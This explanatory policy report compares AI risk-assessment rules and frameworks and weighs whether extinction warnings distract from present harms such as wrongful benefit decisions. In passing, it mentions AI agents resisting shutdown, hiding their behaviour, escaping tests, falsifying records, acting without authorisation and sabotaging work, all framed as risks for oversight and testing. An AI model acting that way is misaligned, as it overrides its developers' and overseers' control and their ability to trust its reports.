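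### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI by risk before any assessment begins. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and most of the duties it imposes concern "high-risk" systems, including those that authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. In the Act's terms, the supplier of the benefits-fraud algorithm is a "provider" and the benefits agency is a "deployer".

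Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Under the wording in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the agency has to describe six things:

1. how it will use the system
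2. for how long and how often
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

Article 27 contains no rule for ranking harms. An agency could list delayed payments and wrongful prosecutions in either order and still comply. It only has to cover risks "likely to have an impact" on the groups it has identified, so it can leave out most speculative harms.

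Deployers don't have to consult anyone. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says only that they could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The agency must send its results to a national market surveillance authority but doesn't need the authority's approval.

The Article 27 duty to carry out an assessment was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted an amending law that July, known as the Omnibus, which moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules will apply to systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly, though the position of public authorities is unclear. The original Act gave public authorities with older systems until August 2030. An agency that installs a fraud algorithm before December 2027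 may therefore avoid an assessment for years, or altogether, because Article 27 applies to a system's first use. Data protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply.

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment and invited comments until 15 January 2027. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* says that the questions follow the structure of Article 27 and that deployers will have to use the final version. The Commission is also looking for deployers to test the draft on their own systems.

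### Unofficial methods for rating rights

Several unofficial methods go further than Article 27. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, prepared one for researchers applying for EU funding. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, describes it as aligned with the AI Act, though it isn't official EU guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains that the assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious it is and how hard it is to put right. The assessor doesn't convert the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

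For the fraud algorithm, she might rate the risk to social assistance as very high and the risk to freedom of expression as low. Averaging the two would make the system look moderately risky, so keeping them separate stops a low rating for one right from hiding a high rating for another. But if two rights are both rated high and the agency can fix only one problem this year, it can't tell from the ratings which to fix.

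Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights mainly for public authorities, divides the assessment into five phases.

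In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) suggests a shorter procedure, in which an agency describes the system, identifies who could be affected, and then assesses and reduces the harm to each right, starting with the most relevant rights. FRA wants every assessment to cover privacy, equality and access to an effective remedy. It also calls consulting affected people and experts "crucial", which is much stronger than the suggestion in Recital 96.

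### The supplier's duties and two possible loopholes

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the fraud algorithm's supplier to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. European standards bodies are working out the details. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that these bodies had sent a draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, to the Commission, and that public enquiry was still to come. Once the standard is official, suppliers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

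FRA worries that some suppliers will avoid these duties by arguing that their product isn't AI. A fraud algorithm, for example, may be a logistic regression, a common statistical formula that turns a few facts about a person into a probability. Some people read the Act's definition of AI as excluding such simple systems, although these systems can also discriminate.

The other possible loophole is a filter for systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence a decision. Suppliers judge for themselves whether the filter applies, and FRA found that people working on the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. The fraud algorithm's supplier shouldn't be able to use the filter, because the Act doesn't allow it for any system that profiles individuals, though the supplier wouldn't need the filter if it successfully argued that the algorithm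 wasn't AI.

### Systemic risks from general-purpose models

Different articles of the Act cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that arise from these models' advanced capabilities and could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

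The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it and Meta refused, but developers who don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

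Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Mass discrimination by a widely used model could qualify, but companies have more discretion over whether to assess it than they do with the four named risks.

For each risk, signatories estimate likelihood and severity, in numbers or words, and define in advance how much risk they will accept. The Code doesn't rank the four risks. It lists community consultation as one of several ways to gather information, so a company can choose a literature review or an expert panel instead. The requirements for technical scrutiny are stricter, and independent evaluators normally have to test the model.

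The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

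### One law with two tracks

The AI Act doesn't divide harms into present and speculative, but its two sets of duties come close to doing so.

| | Fundamental rights assessment | Systemic-risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The organisation that uses the system | The developer of the model |
| Typical harms | Wrongful benefit decisions, unfair credit scores | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction |
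| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Who enforces them | Mostly national authorities | The AI Office |

The two tracks don't exactly match the division between present and future harms. AI-assisted cyberattacks are a present harm but belong on the systemic-risk track, and an agency's use of a general-purpose model to assess claims would involve both tracks. Article 27 of the EU AI Act also exempts AI in critical infrastructure, so a grid operator doesn't have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment of the AI that helps run its network, even though a failure could cut power to hospitals. The supplier of that AI still has duties under Article 9.

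The division makes sense because a benefits agency knows what happens to claimants but can't test whether a model would resist being shut down, and the model's developer has the opposite problem. But nobody has to compare the results. The national authority receives the agency's assessment, the AI Office receives the developer's, and neither has to decide whether the next million euros should go to preventing wrongful benefit decisions or loss of control.

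The timing also makes people with documented harms wait more than two years longer for an assessment. The EU delayed the high-risk rules to give standards bodies time to finish their work, so the dates don't show that it considers these harms less important.

In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) objects to the risk-based approach as a whole. Regulators have to decide whose risks count and how much risk is acceptable, and Fry argues that these choices reproduce existing inequalities and exclude marginalised groups. This is a fair criticism of Article 27, which lets an agency assess claimants' rights without speaking to a claimant. Fry also argues that some AI technologies are too uncertain for anyone to calculate the probability or impact of their risks. This criticism has less force against the Code of Practice, which lets companies describe a risk in words,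 although a company can conceal how little it knows with a verbal estimate just as easily as with a number.

### NIST and ISO standards

Outside the EU, many organisations use voluntary standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation maps the setting in which it will use a system, measures the risks and decides how to manage them. The govern function covers responsibilities throughout.

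NIST advises organisations to prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. This is close to ranking by harm averted, since an organisation can consider whether it knows how to reduce a risk. NIST also says that if severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them, so both present and speculative harms can justify stopping.

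The framework recommends consulting affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company with a high risk tolerance can therefore decide it needs little consultation, even if other people would bear the risk. The list of harms may also change, because in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

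The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, applies to any kind of risk. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so harm to claimants counts only if the agency makes their welfare one of its objectives or expects the harm to threaten another objective. Organisations choose their own criteria, and likelihood and consequences are two of several factors they should consider. Saeri and colleagues read the standard as recommending a ranking by likelihood-weighted impact, which is more specific than its wording. Organisations should also consult stakeholders, including people who may be affected, at every step. ISO 31000 is a set of guidelines, and organisations can't be certified against it.

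ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, deals specifically with AI and is better suited to the fraud algorithm. It gives guidance on assessing the reasonably foreseeable effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and societies, including effects of misuse. An organisation following it records benefits as well as harms, identifies the people affected and sets its own scales and thresholds, so two agencies could follow it and rank wrongful prosecutions differently. The guidance encourages organisations to involve interested parties but gives claimants no right to take part.

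### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has the most detailed approach to both severity and consultation. Its committee on AI adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024 for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method isn't binding. It has four parts:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team looks for risk factors in the system's purpose, design and setting, and decides whether a fuller assessment is necessary.
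2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team identifies who may be affected, considers how its own members' backgrounds could limit what they notice, and chooses a goal and method for involving people.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team judges the possible harms by their scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team decides how to prevent or reduce the harms and how victims can obtain a remedy.

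HUDERIA assesses harms by their scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three closely match the severity test in the UN Guiding Principles. For the fraud algorithm, a team might find that stopped payments affect more people, but that wrongful prosecutions are graver and harder to reverse. HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining these judgements, so the team has to explain why it puts one harm first.

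The second part applies the idea of situated knowledge. If nobody on a team of data scientists has ever relied on benefits, the team should notice this and look for people who have. But the team can adapt how much it engages them to the circumstances, and they don't gain authority over decisions.

HUDERIA accompanies a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the EU signed in September 2024. Under Article 16, countries are to take account of the severity and probability of potential impacts and, "where appropriate", the views of people whose rights may be affected. The treaty allows countries to use a method other than HUDERIA.

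HUDERIA could also help assess some speculative harms. An assessor can list a gradual loss of democratic control as a risk to democracy even if she can't name an individual victim. HUDERIA is less useful for assessing a sudden loss of control over a powerful model, because it focuses on the context in which people use a particular system.

### Company safety frameworks

The leading AI companies have their own policies for catastrophic risks. These set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises to add safeguards or hold back a model.

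Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misaligned systems that might undermine human control.

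None of the three sets a threshold for biased decisions, invasions of privacy or lost jobs. The companies deal with some of these harms through usage rules, training and tests for bias. These measures can change how a model behaves, but the companies haven't committed to stopping a release if bias exceeds a set level.

OpenAI explains most clearly why its list is short. It sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means the risk could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company can correct many other harms after it releases a model, but it can't recall a biological weapon. Following this reasoning, OpenAI moved persuasion, which had a threshold in the previous version of its framework, to its ordinary rules.

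These criteria exclude most present harms. Discrimination by computer isn't new, and each wrongful decision is small by OpenAI's standard. The criteria also exclude some speculative harms, such as Kasirzadeh's slow collapse, which researchers don't yet know how to measure.

Critics reply that a correction can come too late for people already harmed. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, told Fortune in 2025 that OpenAI's decision on persuasion ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or in authoritarian countries. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and lets OpenAI's chief executive approve the release of dangerous systems.

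A short list of harms makes sense as a test for when to lock down a model. But someone still has to assess the harms that OpenAI excludes, and it is often unclear who will. The agency that buys a model may assume that the developer has checked it for bias, while the developer may see bias as the agency's problem.

Outsiders have little formal power under any of these policies. Anthropic provides for outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind can ask for external advice. The experts are mostly technical specialists, and none of the policies gives affected communities a vote. The companies can also change their policies. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards.

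### Evidence from completed assessments

There is very little evidence on how completed assessments rank harms or whether consultation changes the ranking. Nobody can study mandatory Article 27 assessments before the duty begins in December 2027. The closest evidence is an FRA report based on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five EU countries between summer 2024 and early 2025.

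None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also checked for discrimination. One employer tested its system for bias by gender and age, but the results led to no new measures. One provider said too few customers had shown interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines.

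Interviewees also missed rights that were central to their own work. None of those who dealt with public benefits mentioned the right to social security and social assistance. One expert told FRA that assessors can save time by excluding irrelevant rights at the start, but benefits officials who did this could mistakenly exclude that right.

These interviews can't show how well the new assessments will work, since the duty didn't yet apply and many interviewees were waiting for guidance. But they suggest that a template listing specific rights would help. Experience with data protection impact assessments, which EU law has required for risky uses of personal data since 2018, supports this. These assessments are supposed to cover rights beyond data protection, but Mantelero found that they give those rights limited attention.

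Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found audits from only 18 of 391 employers. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their software. European suppliers will have some of the same freedom to decide whether the high-risk filter applies.

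To learn whether consulting claimants changes how an agency ranks harms, researchers would need its rankings from before and after the consultation and its reasons for any change. Article 27 requires none of these. FRA says public bodies will have to put a summary of their findings in an EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration, but the summary could easily leave out the ranking.

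### Requirements compared

| Instrument | Harms to assess | How to rank them | Consultation with affected communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 (binding from December 2027) | Specific risks to groups the system is likely to affect | No rule | Optional |
| AI Act, systemic risk (binding), with the Code of Practice (voluntary) | Four named risks, plus other systemic risks the developer identifies | Likelihood and severity of each risk; no order among them | Optional; independent evaluators normally required |
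| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (voluntary) | Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems | Impact, likelihood and available resources or methods | Recommended, depending on the organisation's risk tolerance |
| ISO 31000:2018 (voluntary) | Anything that affects the organisation's objectives | The organisation's own criteria | Recommended at every step |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 (voluntary) | Reasonably foreseeable effects on individuals, groups and societies | The organisation's own scales and thresholds | Recommended |
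| HUDERIA (voluntary) | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability; no formula | A full part of the method, adapted to the circumstances |
| Anthropic, 2026 rewrite (company policy) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Capability thresholds; no order among risks | None required; some expert review |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version (company policy) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Five criteria for inclusion, then capability thresholds | None required; expert advice optional |
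| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version (company policy) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Capability thresholds; no order among risks | None required; expert advice optional |

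## Dividing effort between present and future harms

The AI Act and the company policies give no guidance on how a government should split its money between preventing wrongful benefit decisions and preventing loss of control over AI. Many critics of the extinction warnings think concern about catastrophes that may never happen is already drawing too much attention and money away from people whom AI is harming now.

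### What the distraction argument claims

This distraction argument was common in 2023 and returned in autumn 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and military AI while technology executives get rich. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, as saying that doom was "stealing all the attention". *AI and the falling sky* (2024), an article in the Journal of Medical Ethics, says that the focus on extinction by AI also draws attention from AI's benefits and from existential risks unrelated to AI.

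The argument is that present harms get less attention or fewer resources than they would if people talked less about speculative catastrophes. To support this causal claim, it isn't enough to show that extinction gets a lot of attention, since that attention could have come from subjects unrelated to AI. Showing that present harms get too little attention isn't enough either, because governments might have neglected them anyway.

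Even if warnings about future harms draw effort away from present ones, that doesn't show the warnings are mistaken. A hospital that moves nurses from a routine clinic to an epidemic ward leaves the clinic with fewer nurses, but it may be right to do so.

The argument combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| What the warnings might reduce | Evidence that would test this |
|---|---|
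| Public concern about present harms | Experiments that vary what people read |
| Media coverage of present harms | Counts of stories before and after a wave of warnings |
| Research funding and staff | Grants and careers followed over several years |
| Legislation | Bills that lost their place, and the reasons why |

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences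 in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later studies they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

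| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
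| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Study 3 also measured capability on a ten-point scale, where neither change was significant after adjustment.

Only one result suggests distraction. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 was larger and found a slight rise. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 therefore looks unlikely, though a small one is possible.

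The paper's title slightly overstates these results, which show no consistent distraction from present harms. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

The experiments can't show what institutions do. Participants could rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them, but a minister who worries equally about both may have time for only one bill. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas officials hear the warnings for years, often from people who lobby them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise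 and regulators' attention.

Extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best and messages about existential risk did worst, although existential risk came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The team includes campaigners who want governments to guard against extinction, so they had little reason to play down its appeal. But the result does favour their recommended strategy of building support for regulation by talking about jobs and children. They ran the test in October 2025, before the latest warnings.

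People surveyed in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Present and future harms from AI may therefore lose more attention to other issues than to each other.

### Media coverage

The evidence on media coverage is mostly opinion. Prospect complains that journalists hardly questioned the warnings from Anthropic's researchers in September 2026 and ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". That may be true, but the complaint is about how journalists covered extinction and doesn't show that they dropped other stories. Coxon's resignation seems to have had far more coverage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it can't have displaced that story because the attack and the main reports on it came first.

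A proper count should distinguish a smaller share of stories from a smaller number. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI one month, 40 of them on present harms, and 200 the next month, 50 of them on present harms. The share has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent, but the newspaper has run ten more stories on present harms. The distraction argument needs evidence that it would have run even more of them without the warnings about future harms.

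Search data offers slight evidence that vivid present harms can compete with speculative future ones for public attention. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

### Research funding and staff

In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) compare research on bias with research on whether AI systems could deserve moral or legal rights. They argue that interest in hypothetical machines marginalises documented harm to people.

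| | Moral status of AI | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Different grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per publication | 0.143 | 0.434 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

These figures fit the argument poorly. Bias research has about three times as many grants per publication as research on moral status, and seven times as many policy documents. Karthikeyan and Boudourides treat this gap, along with the similar numbers of publications, as the sign of a blind spot. But if research on moral status had attracted more grants, critics would surely have called that neglect of bias too, so it is hard to see which result would have counted against them. Karthikeyan and Boudourides also say their data don't show one subject displacing the other.

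More importantly for the distraction argument, robot rights are a different subject from existential risk. Someone can fear that AI will kill everyone without thinking that it deserves rights. The study also counts grants without comparing their size, and one large grant can be worth more than a hundred small ones.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) relies partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics organisations were still winning grants after that spring's warnings and that search interest in AI ethics and related harms had mostly grown or held steady. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety community than to the ethics community, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Researchers from the ethics community should repeat the analysis, though these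 ties don't make its figures wrong. The analysis also covered only a few months, and foundations often decide on grants long before they announce them.

Newer spending figures are too incomplete to settle the matter. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. That October a group of US foundations launched Humanity AI, promising $500 million over five years to give people more say over AI. These sums aren't comparable, because the first was a single call for proposals from one funder and the second also covers education and culture. No public total for 2026 seems to separate spending on present harms from spending on speculative ones.

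It is harder to move researchers between fields than to move money. Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, so few specialists in welfare algorithms are likely to have switched to studying loss of control. If warnings about future harms do draw people away from present ones, they probably do so earlier, when students choose a subject. Tracking doctoral thesis topics since 2020 would be a good way to check this.

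### Legislation

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into four alleged effects of talking about existential risk: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future systems. For each, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention or resources away from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. For example, they doubt that talk of existential risk explains the dominance of technology executives, because tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down.

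On legislation, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. They also cite California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the order is weak evidence of lasting protection. California's record is now more mixed but still supports their view, since in 2025 Newsom signed one law on catastrophic risks from advanced models and another on companion chatbots.

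However, a list of laws that passed omits any bill that never got a hearing. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the British summit of 2023 emphasised existential risk, which they consider natural for an international meeting. They also concede that some trade-offs are real, since a rule that makes developers remove biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords said exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, though the Lords didn't rule out catastrophic risks.

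To show that the warnings delayed legislation, a researcher would need to find a bill on present harms that had a place in the legislative timetable and lost it to a bill on catastrophes. Interviews with the officials who draw up the timetable would help, because the public record rarely includes the reason a bill lost its place.

### Does work on present harms delay preparation for catastrophe?

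Some people who fear a catastrophe complain instead that a focus on present harms delays preparation for one. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a narrower argument, that policymakers should not treat "speculative risk" as a separate category and then give it low priority.

This claim needs the same kinds of evidence as the distraction argument. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, after concentrating on safety at international meetings in 2023 and 2024. But France also used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, so hopes of economic growth may have pushed safety aside more than concern for benefit claimants did. Newsom's veto is slightly better evidence, because one of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models could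 be just as disruptive as the largest ones. However, he also worried about the burden on California's companies.

Preparing for an AI catastrophe is usually compared to preparing for a pandemic. Governments probably neglected pandemic preparation because voters reward relief more than prevention, which has little to do with campaigners for other causes. So governments tend to neglect rare disasters by default, and the pandemic case doesn't show that people working on present harms are to blame. Governments could neglect preparation for an AI catastrophe even more, since nobody remembers a previous one.

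The pandemic also shows that spending on preparation can be misdirected. The United Kingdom's official inquiry found that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic, because its plans centred on influenza. A government that prepares for one detailed AI scenario could make the same mistake, which is a reason to favour measures that would help in several.

Attention to one danger can also help with another. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* observes that American politicians have used the latest extinction warnings to call for hearings and for pauses on data centres. People who live near a planned data centre and worry about noise or water might welcome such a pause even if they don't believe the warnings.

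### Measures that serve both aims

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks and the connections between them, and recommends a joined-up approach to avoid inefficient specialisation. Four measures fit this advice fairly well.

| Measure | Use against wrongful benefit decisions | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Agencies report payments stopped by mistake | Developers report agents that escape a test or falsify records |
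| Outside audits | Auditors check a random sample of files | Evaluators test whether a model resists being shut down |
| Liability | Claimants recover their losses | Victims of a runaway agent recover theirs |
| Access for researchers | Universities compare error rates between groups | Universities study how unreleased models behave |

One law can create the powers behind each row, such as a duty to report, a right to inspect records and protection for employees who speak up, but whether it serves both aims depends on the details. A reporting scheme limited to incidents that cost more than $1 million will exclude nearly every claimant. Limiting it to completed harm will exclude near misses, such as the signs of unauthorised agent activity that OpenAI saw weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. To serve both aims, a scheme needs a low threshold for harm to individuals and a separate duty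 to report dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone.

Of the four measures, liability differs most in how well it works for present and future harms. It can compensate a claimant and make a developer more careful about small break-ins, but no company could pay for a national catastrophe. Researchers' access also needs different safeguards, to protect claimants' privacy in studies of present harms and to keep dangerous model capabilities from spreading in studies of future ones.

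Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* answers the objection that fixes for present systems won't work on a superintelligence. It points out that early aircraft inspections grew into strict safety rules through decades of learning from failures, and argues that visible benefits now could sustain investment in preventing existential risks. The political argument about sustaining investment is persuasive, but the comparison with aircraft is weaker because investigators could study each crash before the next one, while a permanent loss of control would leave no opportunity to apply what was learned.

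Present AI systems may also affect dangers other than rogue AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how they could increase or reduce existential risk from existing sources. If such an effect is credible, making a current system safer may reduce both present harms and existential risk, without a separate programme for catastrophes.

### Where the regulator has to choose

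The regulator can use the same legal powers against present and future harms, but she may need staff with different skills for each. A statistician who can find discrimination in benefit files may not know how to test whether an AI agent hides its behaviour, and a specialist in AI agents may not recognise an unlawful benefit decision. Training more of both takes years, so if she can hire only one person this month, she has to choose between them.

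Testing capacity is limited too. When a developer gives outside evaluators two weeks with a new model, checking for bias leaves them less time for shutdown tests. Some tests can run at the same time, but people still have to read the results. A longer testing period would ease the conflict, and the developer should pay for it.

Parliamentary time is the hardest resource to expand. A government might save time by regulating benefit decisions and dangerous models in one bill, but opponents of either half could then delay the whole bill. For example, a dispute over superintelligence could leave claimants waiting for their right of appeal. Separate bills avoid this risk but need two places in the timetable.

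### Three rules for dividing a budget

Suppose the regulator has £4 million to divide between audits of benefit systems and preparation for an AI catastrophe. The table uses invented figures to show how many units of expected harm each successive million would avert.

| Programme | First £1m | Second £1m | Third £1m | Fourth £1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12 |
| Preparation | 40 | 36 | 32 | 28 |

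**Funding by marginal benefit** means spending each million where it averts the most additional harm. This extends the earlier ranking by harm averted from the first budget to all of them. The regulator picks 100, 50, 40 and 36, which gives £2 million to each programme and averts 226 units. If she could divide the money as finely as she liked, and benefits fell smoothly, she would choose the amount x for audits at which

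A′(x) = P′(4 − x)

Here A′ and P′ are the harm averted by the last pound spent on audits and on preparation, respectively. If they differed, she could avert more harm by moving a pound from one to the other.

The rule depends on its estimates, and those for preparation are poor. All £4 million would go to audits if preparation were worth a fifth of the table's figure, and to preparation if it were worth five times that figure. An official who trusts only well-measured benefits will therefore favour present harms, and one who accepts any large estimate will favour speculative ones. The rule can also reject a programme that works only once it is complete. A testing laboratory that costs £3 million averts no harm when it is a third built, so a regulator who compares options £1 million at a time would never start it.

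**Reserved minimum shares** protect against a bad estimate. Suppose the regulator believes the low estimate for preparation but still reserves £1 million for it.

| Budget | If the low estimate is right | If the high estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| £4m for audits | 187 | 187 |
| £3m for audits, £1m for preparation | 183 | 375 |

The reserve loses four units if she is right about preparation and gains 188 if she is badly wrong. A minimum for audits would protect claimants in the same way if an official became convinced that only extinction mattered. Claimants would especially benefit from this protection because they have less political influence than AI companies.

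Reserving a share of the budget for either present or future harms can waste money. Once a programme is sure of its funding, its managers have less reason to show results, and other organisations may relabel their work to qualify. Officials may also treat the reserved minimum as all that the programme deserves. A regulator can limit these problems by letting unspent money carry over for a year when no proposal is good enough, and by making the reserve expire unless the regulator renews it. Setting the size of the share still requires judgement, and both affected communities and technical specialists should have a say in it.

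The regulator can decide in advance what evidence would lead her to review the split. For example, she could move £1 million to preparation if agents kept running for a week while their developer tried to stop them. She could move £1 million out of audits if random checks found almost no wrongly stopped payments for two years. The triggers should allow the budget to move in either direction. A wave of headlines shouldn't count as a trigger, since it may contain no new evidence.

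This approach fails if a catastrophe occurs before any trigger. Companies and agencies also control much of the evidence and may dispute or conceal an event that would cost them money, so an outside body should decide whether a trigger has occurred. Even a clear trigger is useless if the regulator has no staff to respond. Part of the reserved £1 million should pay for a small permanent team that can train others quickly, and the regulator should test the team with an exercise each year.
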